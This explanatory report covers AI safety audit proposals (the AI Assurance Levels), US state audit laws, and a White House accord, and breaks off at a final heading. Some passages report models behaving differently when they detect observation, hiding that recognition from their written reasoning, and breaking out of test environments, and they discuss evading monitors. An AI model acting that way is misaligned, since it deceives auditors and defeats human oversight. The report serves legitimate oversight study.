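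## AI Assurance Levels, a proposal for what an audit can promise

An outside review of an AI company can mean three weeks of testing one model, or several years with access to everything the company does. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and more than 30 co-authors proposed four AI Assurance Levels so that readers would know how far they can rely on a given audit. Brundage had co-founded a nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), to promote such audits. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that AVERI works on policy and standards and does not plan to become an auditor.

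Under the proposal, auditors judge a developer as a whole. A company might run a public chatbot with strong safeguards and an internal research model with almost none. Auditors who tested only the chatbot could describe it accurately and still give readers a false picture of the company. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss the same argument for auditing organisations instead of individual models.

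### Four levels of access and trust

| Level | Time | What the auditors can examine | What they take on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, from the outside, with its filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 (moderate) | Months | Some of the inner workings of the main systems; samples of logs and training data; decision records; staff interviews | That their samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
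| 3 (high) | Several years | Every model, record and decision, with automated monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | The same, plus checks on the computer chips, tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

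Auditors at levels 1 and 2 can catch mistakes and carelessness but would probably miss deliberate fraud. At level 3 they should catch most concealment. Level 4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can, such as two governments checking each other's compliance with an AI treaty.

When the proposal appeared, level 1 was the highest level that audits reached in practice. Brundage and his co-authors counted a 2025 review by the evaluation group METR among the first to reach it. METR had examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to sabotage human plans. METR acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and that a developer determined to game the review could have done so.

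The proposal recommends level 1 as a minimum for every frontier developer and level 2 as the next goal for the leaders. One possible definition of a leader is a company that, in the past year, has built a system within three months of the state of the art. Brundage and his co-authors thought level 2 could be ready by mid-2026. They considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible, though heavy investment might make level 3 possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027.

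The cost estimates are very rough. A million dollars is unlikely to be a serious obstacle for a leading developer, but a start-up might abandon a product if it had to pay $300,000 for an audit first. This is a reason to demand higher assurance levels only where a wrong conclusion could do great harm.

### One claim at four levels

Suppose a company claims that its filter blocks at least 99% of requests for help with making a biological weapon, in all its products.

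At level 1, the auditors write 1,000 such requests, and 3 get through the filter. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate extends to about 0.9%, so the result supports the claim for requests like theirs. They can report that the filter worked on the version they tested during those weeks. They can rely only on the company's statements about the other products.

At level 2, auditors also repeat some of the company's own tests, interview staff and confirm that customers use the same model the auditors tested. They might discover that the company ran six tests and published only the best result, or that an engineer switched off the filter for a large customer. They would probably miss the disabled filter if that customer's system was not in their sample.

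At level 3, the auditors can examine every deployment instead of a sample. They can conclude that the filter runs in all the company's products, and their monitoring should alert them if someone switches it off. To fool them, the company would have to tamper with the monitoring.

At level 4, the auditors check the hardware and logs to establish what software the company's computers ran. They can then rule out a secretly running unfiltered copy, even one the company would try hard to hide.

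Auditors are surer of their conclusion at level 4 than at level 1, but the filter is no better, and their conclusion could be that it is bad. No level can rule out an attack that nobody has thought of yet. Brundage and his co-authors accept that unknown weaknesses in the industry's best methods could go undetected even in a level 3 audit.

The model could also mislead the auditors without anyone at the company intending it. In August 2026 the research lab Transluce found that models behave differently depending on whom they think they are talking to (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer people from AI labs more cautiously. Newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised someone.

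Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that such samples do not reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors probably need both tests and records of real use. In the example, the 1,000 test requests might show how the filter handles an attack no customer has tried yet, while records of real use could show whether the model behaves differently outside the tests.

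### When a finding lapses

Brundage and his co-authors want each finding to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. If one of these changes materially, the finding would be flagged or downgraded until auditors review it. They also want the timing of each check to depend on how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as management and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happen, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically.

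Applied to the filter, the scheme might work like this:

| Change | How the auditors learn of it | Effect on the finding |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer makes the filter less strict for some customers | Automated monitoring | It is suspended until they have retested the filter |
| The company releases a new model | The company tells them beforehand | It does not cover the new model until they have reviewed it |
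| Half the staff who investigate blocked requests leave | The next half-yearly review | It may stand for months although part of its basis has gone |
| A stranger publishes a way around the filter | Perhaps from the news | It stands, unless the auditors made the absence of such attacks a condition |

The last case is the hardest because nothing has changed inside the company. Auditors can allow for it by writing conditions about the outside world, as signatories to the EU Code must when they list what would invalidate their own justification.

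They also have to decide which changes are material, and the field has no agreed rule for this. Findings will lapse constantly if every small update counts, but if few do, an old finding can stay in force for a system that has become quite different. One possible compromise, based on the FDA's change control plans, is for the company and its auditors to agree beforehand which updates need only a specified test and which need a new review.

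Level 1 involves little monitoring, so its conclusions go out of date quickly. Outsiders can sometimes detect a change to the model itself from its answers, but researchers have hardly studied whether outsiders could reliably detect a new filter or new hidden instructions. For those changes, auditors need access to the company's records.

### Safety cases limited by time or use

A company can make its safety case easier to defend by narrowing what it covers, much as a carmaker can exclude heavy rain from the conditions in which its car drives itself. The safety cases and reviews published so far limit their scope in several ways.

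Anthropic's 2025 argument about sabotage covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It extended to future models "within a specified scope of applicability", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In a later review of the risk that AI could automate research, METR (2026) limited its conclusion to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. With such limits, auditors don't have to fully review every minor model. But applying the limits requires a way to rank models, and a new model may be weaker than Opus 4.6 overall yet better at the one task that matters to the risk under review.

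Other findings apply only to a specific period. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, between 16 February and 16 March. The report is also limited to internal agents and does not cover the companies' public products. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, carried out from August to October.

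An expiry date is easy to check, and it ends a finding even if nobody notices a change. But the date can come too late. If a finding runs until June and the company gives its agents new powers in April, readers may rely on it for two months after it stops being true.

A limit on use can match the risk more closely than a time limit, but someone has to enforce it. Suppose a safety case covers a model only when vetted customers use it to write software. The company can leave out the risk from anonymous criminals, but its argument fails if a customer resells access to strangers. A cautious auditor would set both limits, so that the finding lapses in June or when the company learns of resale, whichever comes first.

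### Can an auditor test a forecast?

METR did something close to this in November 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a human 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. This measure is called the model's time horizon. METR then projected the trend six months ahead on aggressive assumptions and concluded that, if the trend held, further development would pose little risk of the model automating AI research or copying itself out of human control.

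An invented calculation shows what such a projection involves. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months, or, on a more aggressive assumption, every two. Six months later it would be:

| Horizon at the start | Doubling every four months | Doubling every two months |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 hours (METR's best estimate) | 7.6 hours | 21.6 hours |
| 5.8 hours (top of METR's range) | 16.5 hours | 46.7 hours |

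If the company's safety case assumes that models cannot reliably do a full day's work alone, it holds only in the top left cell. The auditor can therefore ask the company to justify the slow growth rate, add safeguards or accept an earlier expiry date. The table does not cover a sudden break in the trend, which METR said it could not rule out.

To judge the growth rate, an auditor needs evidence that outsiders rarely see, such as the expectations and plans that OpenAI privately shared with METR. An auditor would also want test scores from unreleased models, plans for computing power and new training methods, and the company's earlier forecasts, which could be compared with what happened. At level 1, the auditor would have to take most of this on trust. At level 3, records of how the company used its computers could show whether it was training a much larger model than it had described.

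METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report shows how much an auditor's conclusion can depend on the evidence available to it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from automated AI research was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the release of Opus 4.6, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key area of research. METR recommended larger and more detailed staff surveys about how Anthropic used the model, and more indicators that would give earlier warning of progress.

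An auditor can thus reject weak evidence even for a conclusion that turns out to be right. But the evidence that persuaded METR arrived after the release, too late to affect the decision. Before a release, an auditor can establish only that a forecast is plausible, which ISO/IEC would call validation.

### Finding and supervising the auditors

Only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI when the proposal appeared. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, and AI companies can offer those experts far more money. Brundage told Kahn that auditors could form teams with people from accounting firms, cybersecurity companies, AI safety nonprofits and universities. A lead auditor would take responsibility for the whole audit.

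He and his co-authors also propose an accreditation programme. Auditors would earn a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, then add specialities such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work under a lead auditor, which would let universities supply staff quickly. This should help with levels 1 and 2, but it is less clear that part-time academics could staff the years of close oversight that level 3 requires.

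Long audits also make it harder for auditors to stay independent. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Chiodo agrees that auditors need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he told Krywko that auditors with a desk and invitations to Friday drinks would find it hard to criticise people who had become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Companies could reduce the problem by rotating auditors, but they would repeatedly lose people who understand their systems.

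Brundage and his co-authors also want an overseer, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to check auditors' work. The United States created that board after accounting scandals such as Enron's. The new overseer would be a nonprofit, so that it could pay staff more than a government agency could, but governments would approve its standards. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work and punish serious failures. It could also have a second team repeat an audit with the same access to see whether the conclusions match.

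Such repeats would help prevent box-ticking, in which auditors confirm that a company has the right documents but overlook the danger. The proposal also fixes the aims of an audit but leaves auditors free to choose and change their tests, so a company could look for an auditor with easy tests. Detailed standards hardly exist yet. AVERI staff helped write the first standard from a group of evaluation organisations, which Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes as only an early "bronze standard".

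The accounting board's recent history is a warning for AI oversight. In August 2026 it published inspection reports that showed striking improvements at the four largest accounting firms, which audit companies worth about 80% of the American stock market. The results could have come from better audits or from more lenient inspections, a doubt that CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) raises in its title. The Trump administration had given the board new leadership in February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). Brundage and his co-authors suggest that several governments appoint an AI overseer's board, to make the overseer harder for one government to control.

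Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who audits the AI auditors. Like others in the industry, her firm has an interest in the answer, because it sells accredited AI assurance.

### Who pays?

Accounting firms normally work for the companies they audit, and AI evaluators depend partly on donations and partly on payments from developers. A contract can forbid linking the fee to the result, but the auditor still knows that it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh.

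Accounting rules often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor that earned equal fees from every client would need at least seven clients to stay within 15%, and ten to stay within 10%. There are few frontier developers, so an auditor specializing in them could hardly meet either limit without other clients.

The proposal mentions several alternatives but does not choose among them:

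- Insurers could pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. They may care less about catastrophes that their policies exclude.
- Developers could pay a levy into a common fund, and a regulator or independent body would choose the auditors. This breaks the link between client and auditor, but every developer has to take part.
- Businesses that use AI in sensitive work could share the cost. They want reliable products, though they may know little about the developer's internal models.

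Brundage and his co-authors wanted progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to having the audited company pay for its audit, and at level 3 they would no longer allow it to pay. AVERI also has interests of its own. Brundage discloses that its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer, and that several developers have offered it free use of their models.

Companies also need a reason to accept an audit. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group of AI developers, supports outside assessments "where appropriate", which largely leaves the decision to each company. Illinois has made audits a legal requirement, but elsewhere demand may have to come from customers, insurers and investors.

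### What auditors can publish

Deeper audits show auditors more of a company's secrets, and the company may fear that the auditors will leak its methods or the weaknesses of its filters. To reduce this risk, auditors can work on the company's premises or divide sensitive material among several teams. Software can also let auditors test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

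Publication is also disputed. Amodei wants Anthropic to keep the right to remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves this right has already given up on safety. METR's practice offers a compromise. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, it read the full text and assessed the removals, including their scope and whether it agreed with the stated reasons. Readers could not see the removed passages, but they had an outsider's opinion on whether Anthropic was right to remove them.

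An auditor who publishes unfavourable findings may face a lawsuit, particularly if the company's share price falls. Most auditors are far smaller than the developers they examine, so they might avoid the riskiest systems. Brundage and his co-authors propose safe harbours, which are legal protections for people who test AI systems in good faith and follow agreed rules on disclosure. Developers could offer similar protections in their contracts now, and also agree not to suspend testers' accounts.

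Blanket immunity would protect auditors even if they approved the biological weapons filter without running the agreed tests. The proposal would therefore protect only auditors who follow established good practice, and it would not let a safe harbour free both the developer and the auditor from liability for the same harm.

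## State laws on AI audits in Illinois, California and Virginia

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California has passed two laws about who may audit AI, but neither requires any company to have an audit. Virginia has so far only ordered a study.

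| Law | Status | What it does about audits |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Large developers must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Passed in 2025; in force | Companies publish safety frameworks but need no audit |
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026 | A state agency must set criteria for verification organisations by 1 January 2028 |
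| California AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026 | Auditors must register with the state from 1 January 2029 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Signed 8 April 2026 | A legislative commission studies verification; its report was due on 1 November 2026 |

### Which developers Illinois covers

The audit requirement in Illinois's SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The operations include any later fine-tuning. The computing threshold is ten times the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk.

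A laboratory with a very dangerous model and revenue of $400 million would not need an audit, but would still have to report serious incidents. The computing threshold could also miss more models over time. If a model needs 2 × 10^26 operations in 2027 and better methods halve the number needed every year, an equally capable model would need only 0.5 × 10^26 in 2029, and the Act would no longer cover it.

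The Act covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. The Act does not cover a program that wrongly rejects thousands of job applicants.

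The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The Act does not require companies to adopt a safety framework until 1 January 2028 either, so an auditor hired that day would have almost nothing to examine. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or later.

### Who may audit, and what they see

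The Illinois General Assembly let developers choose their own auditors. An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but no state body licenses or approves auditors. The auditor and developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result, but the auditor could still want the developer to hire it again the next year.

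The developer must provide "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The developer can require auditors to read the material on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. The Act does not mention access to the models, so an auditor who wants to run tests may have to argue that the tests are necessary to check compliance.

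The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend ways to ensure compliance. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority, and disclose its own methods and conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

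A developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency are also entitled only to a redacted copy, so they could find it hard to tell whether a developer has used one of these exceptions to hide an embarrassing finding.

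A developer that skips the audit, publishes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company covered, these maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue. By comparison, the AI Office's maximum fine for general-purpose models is at least 3% of turnover.

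### Compliance or adequacy?

The Illinois auditor checks whether a company follows its framework and the Act, and generally does not have to judge whether the framework is good enough. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) therefore calls the review a compliance audit.

The Act defines the audit as one of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", and the section requires a framework that "describes how" the developer approaches ten topics. These include thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, the security of model weights, and risks from the developer's own use of its models. The developer must cover every topic, publish the framework and follow it. But the developer decides where to set the thresholds, and the Act requires no safety margin.

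Suppose two companies use the same test of hacking skill and agree that a model becomes dangerous at 60 points. Company A's framework has no safety margin, while company B's has a 10-point margin.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the framework | Release only models that score below 60 | Release only models that score below 50 |
| Score of the model it released | 58 | 52 |
| Finding of a compliance audit | The company followed its framework | The company broke its framework |
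| Finding of an adequacy audit | The rule is too weak, since testers who missed 2 points of ability would have let a dangerous model through | The rule is sound, but the company ignored it |

Company B released the safer model but could have to pay $1 million, while company A gets a clean report. B's auditor is right to object, because a margin does little good if managers can ignore it. But this outcome gives both companies a reason to promise less. B could avoid the problem next time by cutting its margin to 5 points, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

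The auditor could still address the weakness of A's framework indirectly. If A claimed publicly that its rule left ample room for error, this might count as a misleading statement about risk. The framework must also describe how the company incorporates national and international standards. If A wrote that it followed a standard with a required margin, the auditor could hold A to that margin.

Signatories to the EU Code of Practice already have to keep an appropriate safety margin, but the Code does not require any outsider to check whether managers respected it. If a signatory writes the margin into the framework it publishes for Illinois, the state's auditor will check this. However, the company could use a separate framework for Illinois that leaves the margin out.

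Limiting the audit to compliance makes some sense, because an auditor needs written criteria and nobody has agreed how large a margin should be. Two competent auditors could disagree about A's framework, and it would be hard to justify fining the company because it had hired the stricter one. But the legislature could have asked for an opinion on adequacy without attaching a penalty. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that outsiders can give such an opinion, since METR criticised Anthropic's evidence even where it accepted the conclusion.

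The Act also leaves open how deeply the auditor should look, so audits at quite different AI Assurance Levels might satisfy it.

### Updating the framework

A developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". The developer must also describe in the framework any criteria for updating it and how the developer decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. This report is a public summary of the model's risks and tests, due at or before release.

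The duty to justify material changes should help outsiders tell whether a company has learned something or weakened a promise, but it does not limit what the company may change. Anthropic already explained its revisions when it dropped its sixfold buffer and its unconditional promise to pause. Both changes would probably have been lawful in Illinois.

The Act has few other provisions for future conditions. It does not require companies to forecast what their models will be able to do, or to test more often when progress speeds up. Companies must send the state a summary of risks from their internal use of models every three months, but they may propose another "reasonable" schedule. Quarterly summaries could reveal a trend sooner than a yearly audit would.

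The audit covers past compliance. If an auditor reports in November 2028 that company A followed its framework, and the company releases a much stronger model in December, nobody has to revisit the finding until the next audit. Company A must publish a transparency report on the new model, but it writes that report itself.

From January 2029, the emergency management agency will report to the legislature every year and may recommend changes to the Act. Only lawmakers could make these changes, even to correct an outdated computing threshold. The agency can act alone only to let developers comply instead with a federal law or guidance document that requires equivalent audits and incident reports.

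### SB 53 and the shortage of evaluators

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois Act closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and of New York's amended RAISE Act. Those laws also require large developers to publish a framework, but they rely on the developers themselves to report whether they followed it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes Illinois's audit requirement as part of a wider move from disclosure to independent verification.

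*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) is the fullest study of how to implement SB 53. Thirteen writers led by Scott Singer produced it for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. It starts from the dilemma that lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence lawmakers lack by trusting companies to design their own safety practices and giving government bodies the power to check what the companies disclose.

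The power to check AI systems is of little use without people who can do the checking. Ziosi et al. conclude that California must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that might fully automate AI research. They defend SB 53 as a critical first step but think further steps should follow.

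The study reports that, since finishing their work on it, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves suggest that the pool of experts is small. They spread knowledge, but they also make it harder to find reviewers with no ties to the companies.

The study also treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of California's main choices. Detail matters even more where an auditor will check the framework, because a company that promises only "an appropriate margin" can hardly fail an audit. A company could fail if it had promised a 10-point margin and a new test every four months. If California required detailed frameworks, and companies used the same framework in both states, auditors in Illinois would have more to check.

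### California's criteria and register for auditors

SB 813 should eventually help with the shortage of evaluators. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, requires the existing Government Operations Agency to develop criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and procedures for suspending them, by 1 January 2028. An earlier version would have given this work to a new AI standards and safety commission. Designated organisations must be able to assess the risks of AI systems and choose suitable measurements. They must be free of the assessed company's control, but may accept payment from it at market rates.

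Working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies must advise on the standards and criteria. This mix should make it harder for one company to write rules that suit its own products. The agency must keep revising the criteria as technology, law and industry standards change, and can do so without a new vote in the legislature. That makes SB 813 easier to keep up to date than the Illinois Act, although the agency revises only the criteria for auditors, not a safety requirement for AI.

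Companies do not have to hire a verification organisation, but doing so may help them in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. The Texas law goes further, since substantial compliance with a recognised framework can free a company from liability.

An earlier version of SB 813 came closer to auditing adequacy. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, that version included audits of compliance with state law and audits against an "advanced safety standard". The final text defines an audit only in terms of compliance with state law. Designated organisations will need the expertise to judge whether a developer's thresholds are sensible, but neither California nor Illinois requires a developer to ask for that judgement.

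Under AB 1405, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a compliance audit from 1 January 2029 without registering with the agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must describe their methods and the standards they use, and the agency can investigate complaints and remove auditors from the register. The agency does not have to test auditors' competence before registering them, so registration provides much weaker assurance than accreditation.

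A registered auditor must report whether the company followed the internal safety standards that fall within the audit's scope. The auditor must also list the audit's limitations, including gaps in the evidence or access it received. Illinois doesn't explicitly require auditors to list limitations. Such a requirement would help readers see whether the auditor had tested a model or only read about the tests.

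Under AB 1405's independence rules, auditors may not examine their own earlier work, and people who held a relevant job at the company in the past 12 months may not take part in the audit. Earlier versions would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final text specifically forbids them to seek or accept one only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could give a company a favourable report and apply for a job there soon afterwards. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

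### Virginia's study

As introduced in January 2026, Virginia's HB 797 would have let verification organisations apply for a licence from the state's information technology agency, with an advisory board to help supervise them (Virginia Public Access Project, 2026). Lawmakers reduced the bill to a study, and it became law on 8 April, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026).

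The final text, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026), directs the Joint Commission on Technology and Science to consider whether a framework for such organisations is feasible, and to address licensing only if it recommends one. Among other things, the commission must examine whether "identifiable and measurable metrics" for levels of risk exist. If it finds no usable metrics, licensing organisations to apply them will be hard to justify. The organisations would assess AI against best practices for preventing injury and property damage, so the study concerns adequacy more directly than the Illinois audit does.

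Delegate Cliff Hayes, who voted for HB 797, said in October that Virginia would regulate AI in 2027. He spoke on the day another legislative commission made its own recommendations (Kutner (2026), in *Delegate*).

### Supporters, developers and the patchwork objection

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026)). Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). Governor Pritzker presented the law as a way for Illinois to lead the country (JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026)). In California, SB 813's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, argued that the state had to act because the federal government was "unable or unwilling"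 to (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

Supporters often compare AI audits with financial ones. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* points out that accounting firms stake their reputation on a client's figures, and that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's. The comparison supports making auditors independent and their reports public. It is weaker on what auditors check, because accountants apply accounting rules that also cover a company's competitors, whereas in Illinois each developer writes most of the rules its auditor will apply.

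OpenAI and Anthropic backed all three laws, MLex (2026) reports, though both would prefer federal standards. Chris Lehane of OpenAI wants national rules on assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information, and thinks California can "help establish the rules of the road" until Congress acts. The companies' support is not very surprising, because both already publish frameworks and work with outside evaluators, and Brundage and his co-authors estimate that a limited audit would cost even the smallest company covered only around 0.1% of its revenue. Some industry groups objected to the audit requirement, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*.

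Critics fear that developers will have to satisfy different rules in every state. Levi and colleagues say SB 315 adds to an emerging patchwork. BSA, a software trade association, told MLex that California was creating a separate regime while national and international standards were still developing, and that this would add to the fragmentation.

The patchwork of state laws is small so far. Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common model emerging, because California, New York and Illinois share most of their definitions and thresholds. Illinois also bars its cities from writing their own rules for frontier models. Only Illinois requires an annual audit of frontier developers, so they cannot yet face conflicting audit requirements from different states. SB 813 also directs the agency to follow existing audit standards and accept equivalent reports where practicable.

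Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, expects more states to follow California and calls 2027 "the year of the AI audit". If Virginia licensed auditors and another state required auditors to judge whether a developer's framework was adequate, the developer might need several auditors to examine it against different criteria.

BSA's complaint about timing applies more to Illinois than to California. Illinois audits begin on the day California's criteria are due and a year before its register opens, so the first auditors must rely on "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist for frontier AI. Waiting for standards has drawbacks too, as the EU's postponement of duties for high-risk systems shows. An early mandate at least gives auditors a reason to develop standards and gives the legislature a chance to see from the first published reports what a compliance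 audit misses.

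## The White House accord and proposals for an industry standards body

No federal law requires American AI developers to hire safety auditors. The closest equivalent is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Separately, federal officials review some new models before release, under a framework they have not published. Several AI companies want a more permanent arrangement and have proposed standards that would change as their models improve.

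### Four commitments by six companies

The text of the accord fits on one page, with the signatures on another. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Nvidia signed it, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the EU Code of Practice, are not among the six.

Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control. Suppose a company is testing a coding model in a sealed environment, and someone has set up the network wrongly, so that the model can reach the internet:

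| Layer | What the company commits to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from entering outside systems | An alarm should sound when the model contacts an outside computer |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | The team contacts an outside computer on purpose and finds the alarm switched off |
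| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent outsider assess the controls | The auditor repeats the trial after the repair |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other three layers and make sure problems are fixed | Directors ask why the alarm was off for two months |

The example resembles the break-ins during testing at OpenAI and Anthropic. By the end of September, Anthropic's count had risen to four, and Meta had also disclosed a case.

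The internal team and the board committee fill a governance gap that Stelling and colleagues found in most companies' safety frameworks. But the four commitments do not specify a level of ability at which a company must stop, or a safety margin below that level, so each company still sets its own limit, as it does under NIST's framework.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signers also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

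A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, follows up on the accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. The period ends on 12 February 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and helps lead its working group on the accord. Another member is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and similar problems. The White House says members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the first meeting.

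### The deadlines agreed in December

The accord itself contained no dates. The task force and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
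| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance (an aim) |

The companies also promised roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

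A company has to hire an auditor by 31 December, but the schedule sets no date for the auditor to finish or for the company to put the safeguards fully into practice. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the companies are to monitor how models behave in "critical areas" that are not defined, and that there are no clear penalties for missing a deadline.

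The auditor also arrives a month before the company's minimum standards are due, so at first there may be little to audit against. The board committee should then meet by the end of January, but even the most limited audit that Brundage and his co-authors describe takes weeks to a few months, so at that first meeting directors will probably hear mostly from the company's own staff.

Still, if the companies keep to the schedule, each will have an outside auditor a year before the Illinois audit requirement begins.

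### Who counts as an independent auditor?

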